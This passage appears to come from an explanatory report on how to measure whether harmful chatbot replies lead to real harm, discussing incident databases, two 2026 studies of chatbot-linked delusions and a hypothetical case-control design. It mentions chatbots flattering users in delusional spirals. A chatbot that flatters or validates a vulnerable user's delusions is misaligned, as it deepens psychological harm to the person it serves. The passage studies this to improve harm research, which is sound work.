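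Even the recorded incidents are often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by people who run the database, describes some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm as unavoidable. Incident data are therefore best at showing that a kind of failure is possible. One well-documented poisoning can refute the claim that bland text is always safe, but such reports can't show how often bland text is dangerous, however many there are.

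No published study appears to have scored a broad set of chatbot outputs for severity and then compared the scores with what happened to the readers. Two studies of delusions come fairly close. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) coded 185 first-hand and second-hand reports for both the chatbot's behaviour and the outcome. It took both from the same account, so people who suffered more may also have described the chatbot more harshly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) avoids that problem by using the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. But it excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions and has no comparison group, so even if the chatbot flattered all 19 people, it may also have flattered thousands of others who came to no harm.

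Epidemiologists use case-control studies to compare people who had an outcome with similar people who didn't. The same design could test whether severity ratings predict harm. Suppose that raters who don't know the outcomes find severe replies in the logs of 30 of 100 harmed users and 10 of 100 unharmed ones. The odds of having received a severe reply would be 30/70 among the harmed users and 10/90 among the unharmed, a ratio of about 3.9. That would be direct evidence that the ratings carry information about harm, though people already in crisis may also draw more severe replies from a chatbot. The ratings would still have missed 70 of the 100 harmed users. Such a study would need a chatbot operator's cooperation, because incident databases don't collect conversations that ended well.
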